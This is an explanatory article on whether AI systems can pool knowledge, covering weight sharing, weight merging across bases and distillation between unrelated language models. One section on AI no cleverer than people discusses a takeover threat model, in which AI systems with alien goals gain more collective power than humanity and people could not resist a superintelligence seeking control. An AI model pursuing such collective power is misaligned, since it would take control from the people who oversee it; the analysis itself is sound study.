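# Distillation between unrelated AI models as an alternative to merging their weights

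## What is meant by the claim that AI systems can pool their knowledge?

Pooling knowledge means combining what several AI systems have learned separately, so that one or all of them can use all of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has argued since 2023 that digital systems do this far better than people can. Similar arguments about hypothetical digital minds go back at least to 2012. Merging two models by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers inside them, normally works only when both models started from the same weights. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, does not require this, so it is the obvious candidate for passing knowledge between systems that different companies built from scratch.

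### Where a model keeps what it has learned

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. Hinton gave an example in an interview that Yascha Mounk published as *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. A unit receives the brightness of six pixels, three in a left column and three in a right column. The connections from the left column have large positive weights, and those from the right have large negative weights. If both columns are equally bright, the inputs cancel and the unit stays off. The unit switches on when the left column is bright and the right is dark, so it detects a small piece of vertical edge. Units in the next layer respond to arrangements of edges that might be a beak or an eye, later ones respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions,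 and the last layer outputs "bird" or "not bird".

Training sets these numbers automatically. It starts from random weights, which give useless answers, and compares the network's outputs with the correct ones. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for all the weights at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the result, and each weight is moved a little in that direction. If the network gave a picture of a bird a 55% chance of being a bird, one adjustment might aim for 55.001%. Language models learn the same way, with the next word of a text as the correct answer, and the biggest have about a trillion weights. Their knowledge is spread across those weights, so there is no list of facts that someone could copy into another model.

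A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, which determines how many weights it has and what each one does. Developers usually spend most of their effort on a base model, which is trained on an enormous body of text. They then make more specialised models from it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as medical questions or computer code. Two models are related if they share a base, meaning that they started from the same weights. Unrelated models started from different weights and were trained separately, even if their architectures match. A model family is a developer's release series, such as Qwen3. Its members usually share training data and methods, but not always a base.

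Three techniques matter for what follows:

- Weight merging makes one model by arithmetic on the weights of several, with little or no further training.
- Weight sharing runs copies of one model on different data and combines their weight changes, so that every copy gets the result.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

The arithmetic of weight sharing is short. Suppose N copies all have weights w, and copy number i, after seeing its own portion of the data, computes a change Δᵢ. Every copy then moves to

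w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.

After copies of a model pool what they have learned, they are identical again, and the operator can repeat the cycle as often as they like. Merging typically happens once, after the models have been trained separately. In the simplest case, the new model's weights are the average of the old ones. Distillation doesn't change the teacher's weights. The student may have a different size or architecture, because it needs only the teacher's outputs to imitate.

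### Who says that AI systems pool knowledge

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 lecture at MIT, Hinton says that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He gives this as the reason that chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The agents can be identical because digital computers run the same program in the same way on any suitable machine, though this uses a lot of energy. Low-power analogue machines, which would be closer to biology, could instead use a learning procedure that exploits the quirks of one particular piece of hardware. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge dies with the machine. The only way he describes of saving that knowledge is to have a younger machine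 mimic the older one's outputs, and he adds that "education is a slow and painful process."

Hinton has hardly changed the argument since. It appears in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for a talk he gave that May, and in the abstract of his 2025 lecture in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* series. In a 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he described a "very democratic" procedure in which each copy of a model works out how its own weights should change and all the copies then adopt the average.

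Hinton is talking about copies of one model, which the Bristol abstract calls "exactly the same neural network" and the MIT abstract calls "identical digital agents". None of these statements extends the averaging to two models that different companies trained separately. The slow alternative, in which one machine mimics another's outputs, amounts to distillation. Hinton presents it as the method that mortal hardware has to rely on, and people are in much the same position, since nobody can copy connection strengths from one brain to another.

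The older literature concerns minds that were still hypothetical. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the advantages that a mind running on a computer might have over humans, whether it is an artificial general intelligence or an "upload", a human mind transferred into software. It lists copying, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills as co-operative advantages. Sotala reasoned that people misunderstand one another because they attach the same words to different concepts, and that copies of one mind would have fewer misunderstandings because their concepts would be very similar. He also proposed that digital minds could share skills as self-contained modules, "to the extent that skills can be modularized". He cautioned that several of the advantages, including skill transfer, assume that digital minds are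 easy to understand and modify, and would be smaller if they are not.

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, considered a more drastic possibility, in which two brains are connected so thoroughly that they become one. They reasoned from split-brain surgery. Severing the 200 to 250 million fibres that join the two hemispheres appears to produce two separate minds, so adding comparable connections between two people might reverse the process. In one of their examples, an economist and a physicist joined this way could notice a link between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. They also described a milder variant, in which one mind receives another's memories but keeps its own ways of thinking.

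*Coalescing Minds* proposes letting several streams of thought share one memory by combining the changes that each stream makes to the connections, which is close to Hinton's averaging. But it does not assume that two separately formed systems would understand each other immediately. In its scheme, each brain is linked to an artificial extension, an "exocortex", and brain and extension must learn what each other's signals mean. The paper estimates that this would take at least days and more probably months or years. Strangers could then link up quickly if their extensions used a standard interface, much as people who share a language can talk immediately.

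The most expansive recent version of the claim comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay about companies staffed entirely by AIs that can do basically anything a human can. Patel was 25% confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work. He imagines "mega-Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive that keeps sending out specialised distilled copies of itself and reabsorbing what they learn. Patel's crudest method for reabsorbing it is averaging weights, but he also suggests written summaries, direct edits to the weights, and the exchange of latent representations, the internal number patterns a network computes before it produces any words. In his account, tacit knowledge from millions of copies would pass intact to the whole firm. In a footnote, however, he wonders whether communication in discrete tokens (the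 word-sized units that language models read and write) might be worth keeping, because compressing a thought forces some insight into it.

### Why it matters for AI that is no cleverer than people

By pooling their knowledge, AI systems could become dangerous even if none of them were far more intelligent than any human. Many arguments about dangerous AI start instead from a system that is. Sotala distinguished intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, from "optimization power", its overall ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. He feared a population of digital minds with goals very unlike humanity's and, as a group, more optimization power than humanity. No single member would need to outthink the best humans. For example, a million systems at the level of a very good engineer would be formidable if each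 also had whatever the others had learned that week.

Patel makes a similar point about economics, arguing that people who expect human-level AI fixate on how smart each model will be and overlook collective advantages that have "nothing to do with raw IQ". Though danger is not his main subject, he foresees a worse version of an old corporate problem, in which AI managers know everything and human shareholders know roughly nothing. Hinton argues that sharing weights lets machines acquire far more knowledge than people, so they may soon be much more intelligent too. He adds that people would be unlikely to resist effectively if a superintelligence wanted control.

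Sotala reported the sceptics' reply that corporations, governments and universities already pool the abilities of many individuals and are more powerful than any one person. On this view, AI might add to the power of organisations without changing its nature. Sotala answered that human organisations grow less efficient as they get larger, that small interest groups can capture them, and that they cannot use the co-operative advantages open to digital minds. Much of this answer depends on digital minds being able to pool their knowledge about as well as he supposed.

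Which systems can pool their knowledge also matters. If only copies of one model can, a discovery made by one company's systems stays there unless someone takes it elsewhere. If unrelated models can too, far more systems might act on a newly learned skill, harmless or not, and no single company controls them all.

### Four claims under one name

Writers on the subject move between claims of very different strength. The most modest, the advantage claim, is that AI systems spread what they learn faster and more fully than people do. Hinton makes it in the University of Bristol abstract when he calls digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. Human teaching is a low standard for comparison, so the claim could be true even if a good deal of knowledge were lost in every transfer.

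The lossless claim is that whatever one AI system learns, the others receive completely and at once. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes Hinton telling a conference in May 2023 that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". He was speaking loosely to an audience, about copies of the same model. Even for copies, averaging alone does not guarantee this, because a change that only one copy in a thousand computes enters the average at a thousandth of its original size. Repeated rounds of training can build it up.

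Neither of those claims specifies which systems can take part. The universal claim is that any AI systems can pool their knowledge this way, including unrelated ones and those of rival developers. Sotala came close to it when he wrote that a mind which had mastered a skill "could share it with all the others", since the minds he was describing need not be copies. Patel was describing a single firm when he forecast, in even broader terms, that every AI will "perfectly mind meld with every other". Nobody quoted here explicitly argues that competitors' systems could do the same, but readers can easily assume it because "AI" in the singular makes all the systems sound like one thing.

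The last claim, fusion, is that separate AI minds can be joined into one. It comes from Sotala and Valpola, who imagined two people ending up with a single conscious process that has access to the knowledge of both brains. Their paper dealt with human brains and uploads, not language models. Weight merging is easily compared to fusion because it turns two models into one, but fusion is a claim about what happens to the minds, and two systems could exchange all their knowledge while remaining separate.

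Someone can consistently accept the advantage claim and reject the others, so it is a mistake to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, identical copies of a model can average their weight changes, but that is not a reason to think that any two AIs could merge.

### The argument in steps

When people claim that AI systems can pool their knowledge, the evidence they most often overstate is successful weight merging, because it produces one model with abilities from several. People disagree about what this proves.

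1. Engineers have merged the weights of separately fine-tuned models and obtained one model with skills from each. So AI systems can pool what they have learned.
2. Merging normally works only between models that share a base.
3. So the success of merging is not evidence that unrelated systems, such as those of rival developers, can pool what they have learned.
4. Distillation needs no shared base, because the student works from the teacher's outputs and never touches its weights.
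5. So unrelated systems can pool what they have learned after all, and the limit on merging does not matter.

Steps 1 to 3 restrict the evidence, and steps 4 and 5 are meant to lift that restriction by changing the method. Whether they succeed depends partly on how much of a teacher's skill a student can learn from its outputs, and what resources that takes. It also depends on which of the four claims step 5 is supposed to support. Distillation has to meet only a fairly low standard if "pool" means that a useful skill transfers faster than a person could teach it. But a student that picks up most of its teacher's ability in one subject falls well short if "pool" means that everything one system learns reaches all the others. Distillation also leaves the teacher unchanged, so combining what two models have learned takes either two rounds of training, one in each direction, or a third model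 that learns from both.

In his abstracts, Hinton describes mimicking another machine's outputs as a slow and painful method, left to hardware that cannot share weights. Two unrelated digital models are in much the same position, and step 5 relies on this method to connect them, which makes the step harder to accept at face value.

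## Why does weight merging need a shared base, and how far has that limit moved?

Adding or averaging two networks' weights makes sense only if weights in the same position have the same function in both. This is mostly true of models fine-tuned from the same base, but not of models trained from different random weights. Since 2022, researchers have found ways to align the weights of some small networks that had different starting weights, and in 2026 three groups merged language models of different sizes or families. Most of their gains were small, and the tests were narrow.

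### Averages and task vectors

Call the base model's weights w, and the weights of N specialists fine-tuned from it w₁ to w_N. A plain average of the specialists is:

(w₁ + … + w_N) / N.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model. The result was often better than the best single version and took no more compute to run.

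Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced a more flexible recipe. They subtract the base from each specialist to get a "task vector", τᵢ = wᵢ − w, which records what fine-tuning changed. The merged model is then

w + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Nτ_N,

where each λ sets how strongly to apply one specialist's changes. If every λ is 1/N, this is the plain average again.

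The base enters this formula twice, once as the thing subtracted and once as the starting point. Now suppose that two specialists come from different bases, u and v. Their average is

(u + v)/2 + (τ₁ + τ₂)/2.

Merging now adds the specialists' changes to (u + v)/2, the average of two base models. Nobody has trained that average, and if it doesn't work as a network, the changes are unlikely to fix it.

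The arithmetic works well when the models share a base. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image-recognition model, separately on eight tasks that included traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. Adding two task vectors to the base gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%, so combining many tasks reduced accuracy more, even with a shared base. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, which may be why they interfered so little. The method requires identical architectures, and in every experiment the models started from the same pretrained weights.

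### How two units can break an average

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong without a shared base. Its hidden units are of a common type called relu, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Network A has two of them and computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x).

The weights into the two units are (1, −1), and so are the weights out of them. The first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones, so the output always equals x.

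Network B is A with its two units swapped. Its input and output weights are both (−1, 1), and it also computes x. But averaging A and B position by position makes all four weights zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every x.

If fine-tuning changes A's outgoing weights to (1.2, −1.2), A computes 1.2x. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the originals gives outgoing weights of (1.1, −1.1) and an output of 1.1x, halfway between the two models' outputs.

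Task vectors fail in the same way across different bases. If B learns to compute 1.2x, its outgoing weights move from (−1, 1) to (−1.2, 1.2), so its task vector is (−0.2, 0.2). Adding that vector to A gives (0.8, −0.8), which lowers A's output by a fifth instead of raising it.

The general principle is permutation symmetry: reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, never changes what the network computes. If W is the matrix of weights into the layer, b the units' offsets, V the matrix of weights out of it, and P a matrix that reorders the units, the replacement is

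W → PW, b → Pb, V → VPᵀ.

A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the numbers for separate layers multiply. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, counted about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a simple network with three layers of 512 units, and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network. The random seed determines which arrangement a training run reaches. Fine-tuning starts from the arrangement that pretraining reached, so it tends to keep each unit in the role that pretraining gave it (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*).

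### Paths from one model to another

To test whether two models can merge, researchers walk in a straight line between their weights:

(1 − t)w_A + t·w_B, with t running from 0 to 1.

Researchers measure the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, at each point on the line between the two models' weights. The loss barrier is the amount by which the highest loss on the line exceeds the average of the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the models have "linear mode connectivity", and any blend on the line works about as well as its parents. In the two-unit example, a blend of A and B computes (1 − 2t)²x, where t is B's share. The output falls to zero at the midpoint and then rises back to x. A 2% share of B reduces it only slightly, to 0.92x, but a 10% share reduces it to 0.64x.

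According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), two groups reported in 2018 that curved low-loss paths connect separately trained networks. Straight paths were harder to find. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found them between networks that started from the same partly trained weights and then continued training with different randomness.

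Song and Zheng give a bound that helps explain why weight merging needs a shared base. If β limits how sharply the loss can curve, the averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most (β/8)‖w₁ − w₂‖², where ‖w₁ − w₂‖² is the squared distance between their weights. Models tuned from one base usually lie close together, which limits the possible increase in loss. For distant models, the bound is large, so the loss may rise a lot but need not. Even with a shared base, Ilharco and colleagues found that merging suffered when fine-tuning took larger steps.

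*Git Re-Basin* tested a 2021 conjecture that ordinary training runs all end in the same low-loss region once the networks' units are suitably reordered. The paper offers three ways to find the order. The first matches units that respond alike to the same data. The second matches units with similar weights, which needs no data and takes seconds. The third, which is the slowest and most accurate, searches for the order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks' weights.

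Reordering completely removed the barrier for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but not for narrow ones. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection, it cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture can hold only for networks that ordinary training produces.

In one experiment that comes close to pooling knowledge, they divided CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, unevenly between two networks. One received 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the rest, and the other received the reverse. After reordering made the networks compatible enough to average, the merged network had a lower test loss than either parent, but it wasn't more accurate. It also did worse than a network trained on all the data and worse than combining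 the parents' answers, so the average kept only part of what the two had learned between them.

Reordering units is not enough for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and engineers can rotate that list like a set of coordinates without changing the output if they adjust the surrounding weights to match. Two separately trained transformers may therefore differ by a rotation as well as in the order of their units.

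Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, corrected for both. They trained two small GPT-2-style language models from scratch on the same collection of books. Plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.35, reordering reduced it to about 1.6, and adding a learned rotation reduced it to 0.41. Because these losses are logarithms of probabilities, a barrier of 4.35 means that the worst blend gives the correct next token about one-eightieth of the probability that the original models give it, on a geometric average. At 0.41, it gives about two-thirds. With small image transformers, the barrier fell to zero.

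Theus and colleagues needed training data to learn the rotation, though a quarter of one pass through it was enough for GPT-2. They also connected image transformers of two different widths, but only blends weighted towards the larger model avoided a rise in loss. The two language models were trained on the same books with the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), so the experiment couldn't show whether a blend would combine different knowledge.

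Other work has widened the range of networks that researchers can connect. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to separately trained models that send each input through only some of their sub-networks. It also notes that connections between image networks improve with width and worsen with depth. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* describes a 2026 finding that very wide networks can often be merged without alignment. Their weights act in almost separate directions, so the merged network behaves like the two originals running side by side. However, straight-line connections between raw weights still typically fail, according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026).

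Alignment can correct differences in how two models' weights are ordered or rotated, but it can't create a counterpart for something that only one model has learned. Song and Zheng cite work showing that no straight low-loss path exists between models that rely on fundamentally different features. Different architectures add a more basic problem, because the models have different numbers of weights and many weights in one have no counterpart in the other. If the tokenizers differ too, even the weights that represent individual tokens don't correspond.

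### Merging across architectures

*Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of units that have no counterpart in the other model by matching each unit to a mixture of units. The model that supplies knowledge is the source, and the one that receives it is the target.

1. They run about 2,000 text samples through both models and record how strongly each unit responds.
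2. They measure how closely the responses of each target unit track those of each source unit. Optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost, then expresses each target unit as a weighted mixture of source units. A similar calculation matches the layers.
3. They use these mixtures to rewrite the source's weight matrices in the target's dimensions.
4. They blend the result into the 128 most active target units in each component and leave the other units alone.
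5. Optionally, they then fine-tune the target's own weights while holding the imported part fixed.

For one pair of matched layers, the blend is

W′ = W_A + α·M ⊙ (Q_out W_B Q_inᵀ − W_A).

W_A is the target's weights, W_B is the source's weights, the Q matrices hold the matches between units, M selects the 128 units, and α sets the strength. Values of α between about 0.05 and 0.15 worked best.

Most of the tests transferred knowledge from an 8-billion-weight Meta Llama model to 1-billion-weight Llama models adapted to particular languages. On a Malay exam benchmark, the average across five subject groups rose from 41.7% to 44.5% after the blend, and to 46.5% after fine-tuning. The score on a Cantonese test rose from 25.3% to 27.4%, but guessing would score 25% on its four-option questions. Some tests crossed families. With an Alibaba Qwen model as the source, a Llama finance model improved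 from 0.32 to 0.34, and to 0.35 after fine-tuning.

The size of the source model mattered surprisingly little. When Cui and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-weight source in the Malay test with a 1-billion-weight one, the final average was still 45.9%, a gain of 4.1 points instead of 4.8. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the fine-tuning or some general effect of the procedure, and only a little from the larger model's extra knowledge. They also report that their method beat ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, but they rescaled those scores within each subject, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

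HeteroFusion, the system that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, describe, merges adapters instead of whole models. An adapter is a small add-on that stores what fine-tuning changed. It consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA the model adds to one of its large weight matrices. Chen and colleagues first train adapters for particular tasks on models from different families. They pair adapter components that have the same role, matching layers from the end of each network backwards. A separate transfer network then examines the paired adapters, filters out signals that look unreliable, and calculates a correction ΔB for the target:

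B′ = B + α·ΔB, with A unchanged.

Chen and colleagues train the transfer network to make these corrections using 300 labelled examples from each task involved, adjusting it according to how well the corrected model performs.

In a transfer from Qwen to Llama, HeteroFusion averaged an F1 score of 71.4 across six information-extraction datasets, where the model must pick out things such as names and the relations between them. F1 penalizes both missed items and false alarms. FuseLLM, a distillation method, averaged 63.2, and separate Llama models, each fine-tuned directly on one of the tasks, averaged 78.4.

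Llama fine-tuned on the same 300 examples per task, without Qwen, averaged 67.6. This is the fairest comparison, and it leaves a gain of 3.8 points that the Qwen adapters might explain. Nearly two-thirds of that gain comes from one dataset, FabNER, where the score rose from 63.3 to 77.5. On two of the six datasets, Llama did slightly better without Qwen. HeteroFusion did pass something useful between model families, but adding adapters from a third family, Mistral, brought no further benefit in this test, leaving the average at 71.3.

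The simplest of the 2026 methods requires no matching or training. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) crop the larger model to the smaller one's dimensions by keeping only its first rows, columns and layers. They then take a weighted average of the two models, giving the cropped one a very small share. Mixing 1–5% of a cropped Qwen2.5-32B into Qwen2.5-3B raised the smaller model's average score across 16 benchmarks from 54.6 to 57.2. They also tried the reverse, padding the smaller model with mostly zero weights to fit the larger one. In both directions, performance collapsed when neither model made up at least 90% of the mix.

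In September 2026 the lead author and another group of colleagues used the same approach to import specialist skills. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer*, took four specialists based on Qwen3 models. Two worked on document search, one scored the quality of answers, and one wrote code. The recipient was again Qwen2.5-3B. Their procedure has three steps:

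1. Cut the specialist down to the recipient's shape, either by position, as before, or by keeping the parts that respond most strongly to sample text.
2. Mix the result into the recipient at a share of 0.5–2.5%, leaving the recipient's token weights untouched.
3. Test several shares and compare each with an equal dose of random noise.

In a test of ranking search results, the recipient's average score rose from 13.75 out of 100 to 14.92 with cropping by position, 15.17 with selection by activity, and 14.52 with random noise. Noise therefore produced more than half of the best average gain without any specialist. Results varied widely between datasets. Cropping by position raised the score on one from 27.6 to 45.0 and lowered it on another from 41.5 to 27.1. On code, selection by activity raised the average from 58.6 to 60.2, while cropping by position lowered it slightly.

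Some of the advantage over noise may be real. In the July paper, scores on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 64.3 to 72.6 with the cropped model and only to 65.7 with noise. But it is hard to see why the first few thousand positions of one model should correspond to those of another. The September paper suggests that related Qwen models keep a compatible low-level structure. If so, the method depends on something close to a shared base, even though it appears to work without one. Neither paper tests the method outside the Qwen line. Even the answer-scoring specialist, which comes from another developer, Skywork, was built on a Qwen3 model.

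### Do these methods still count as merging?

Cropping and mixing counts as weight merging, since it is only arithmetic on weights. *Transport and Merge* also counts if it stops after blending the weights, because it uses text samples only to match units. In most tests it did best with an added fine-tuning step, which makes it a combination of merging and ordinary training.

HeteroFusion is the hardest to classify. Chen and colleagues describe earlier cross-family methods as "closer to distillation than to direct model fusion" because they repeatedly query the source models, need suitable data and require further optimisation. HeteroFusion avoids the queries but still needs the data and the optimisation. It uses the source model's weights directly, as a merge does, and produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary merge. But it learns how to combine the weights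 by training on the same tasks used to test it. Its success is therefore weak evidence that two models' weights can be combined without first training another system to do it.

Each of these methods also keeps one model dominant and adds a small or carefully controlled contribution from another. None of the papers reports pooling two large, unrelated language models as equals into one that keeps most of the knowledge of both. Without a shared base, weight merging has therefore moved from no useful transfer to some useful transfer, in one direction and under favourable conditions.

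All these methods also need access to both models' weights. The experiments could use Llama, Qwen and Mistral because their developers publish the weights. A company that keeps its weights secret can prevent a rival from merging with its model, however good the alignment methods become.

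## How does distillation pass a skill between models that share no weights?

Distillation compares what two models output, so their weights never have to correspond. The teacher can supply its next-token probabilities, its own text, or scores for the student's text, and each requires different access to the teacher. Models from different families tend to split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare but doesn't matter when the student trains on text. Researchers now have several workable ways to compare the probabilities, although the students in their tests still fell well short of their teachers.

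### Outputs as a common medium

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They suspected that a "conceptual block" had held the idea back. People tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a model of a different shape could have the same knowledge. They proposed thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs instead. In this sense, two networks have the same knowledge if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, however they calculate them.

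A network with no hidden layer, which can only multiply its input by one weight, can learn the earlier example, f(x) = x, from input-output pairs such as (2, 2) and (−3, −3). The pairs can come from either of the two incompatible networks, A or B.

A language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Each model calculates its probabilities from raw scores called logits. For each of the student's logits, the gradient of the usual distillation loss is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which here gives −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, so the first rises and the other two fall. Backpropagation then calculates how to change the student's weights to produce those shifts. The calculation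 uses the teacher's probabilities but not its weights or architecture.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the original form of distillation, both models process the same input, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For language models, this happens at every position in a text. If q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) is the student's, the loss at one position is

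D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log[q(a)/p(a)],

summed over the vocabulary. This is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example, it is

0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.18 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

Researchers call the teacher's probabilities soft labels. A hard label gives only the correct answer, while soft labels also show which wrong answers are nearly right. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good model gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a much higher chance than it gives to a carrot.

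Such tiny probabilities have little effect on training, so they raised the temperature, T, in the formula that turns logits z into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

A higher temperature flattens the distribution. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Both models use the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

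Experiments by Hinton and colleagues with handwritten digits show how much information soft labels carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels, it made only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and it missed the others mainly because it had learned to treat 3s as very rare. After they corrected this by adjusting a single number, tuned on the test itself, it recognised 98.6%. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

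"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes combining ten speech-recognition networks, each trained from different random weights, by training a single network to match the average of their predictions. The single network kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain that the group of ten had achieved over one ordinary network. Averaging predictions avoids the problem of mismatched units, which averaging the networks' weights would have run into. But all ten networks had learned from the same recordings, so the test couldn't show whether distillation can combine different knowledge.

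Full matching needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but using only the most likely tokens works almost as well. In *CSD*, Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) found that using only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens lowered a student's average score by 0.74%, and using only the top 16 lowered it by 1.74%.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

A student can also learn from the teacher's text alone. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced this method for machine translation. They trained a large teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and then trained a smaller student on those translations as if they were the correct answers. The loss is the ordinary one for language models:

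L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

where x is the prompt, y_t is token number t in the teacher's answer, and y_<t is everything before it. On English-to-German translation, this worked better than matching the teacher's probabilities word by word.

Training on the teacher's text can lead the student to the same result as training on soft labels. If the teacher in the example samples its tokens from its probabilities, it will write the first token 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%. The student's average loss is then 0.986 nats. Of this, 0.802 comes from the teacher's unpredictability, which no student can remove, and the other 0.184 is the forward divergence. But each sample contains only one of the three tokens, so the student needs many samples to learn the probabilities that a single soft label contains.

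For each sentence, Kim and Rush trained the student on the most likely translation that a limited search of the teacher's outputs could find, rather than on a random sample. In their German–English test, that translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average, so the training data left out most of what the teacher might have written. Their best student still ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

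This method needs only the teacher's text, which the student can divide up with its own tokenizer. Text that a model produces for use in training is an example of synthetic data, and developers usually prepare it in four steps:

1. They choose prompts, which determine which of the teacher's skills appear in the data.
2. The teacher answers each prompt, often several times.
3. They remove bad answers, such as solutions with the wrong result or programs that fail their tests.
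4. They train the student on what remains.

*SimCT* (2026), for example, took problems from public collections of mathematics and coding exercises. Each teacher answered every problem eight times, and the researchers kept one answer per problem, checking correctness where they could and applying general quality filters elsewhere. This produced 10,000 examples per teacher.

The filter can make the data more accurate than the teacher. If a teacher solves a problem in a third of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight tries. This improvement depends on having an answer key, so it isn't possible for questions whose answers nobody can check.

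A small dataset may achieve very little. The 10,000 examples in *SimCT* raised the average score of one student, Google's Gemma-2-2B, only from 30.85 to 30.94. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model that reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, after training on another Qwen model's answers to 400,000 prompts. It estimates that reaching 70% in the same way would take about two million prompts. The students and tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the method clearly depends in large part on having this much data.

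### Scoring text the student wrote

A student trained on the teacher's text learns to continue the teacher's writing, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can lead it into text unlike any it trained on, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a worst-case result that if a student makes errors at a small rate ε on the teacher's text, its total error over n steps can grow in proportion to εn². Thinking Machines Lab compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

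On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and returns the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.
4. The student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

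A common choice of loss is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)].

For the same three tokens, it is

0.4 log(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.19 nats.

Thinking Machines Lab avoids calculating the whole sum by scoring only the token that the student wrote, using log p − log q as the penalty. If the student writes the first token, the penalty is −0.56, which is a reward because it is negative. If it writes either of the others, the penalty is 0.69. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, these penalties average 0.19, the same as the full calculation.

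In one of the lab's examples, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. A larger Qwen model, which could solve the problem, gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. It gave almost none to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

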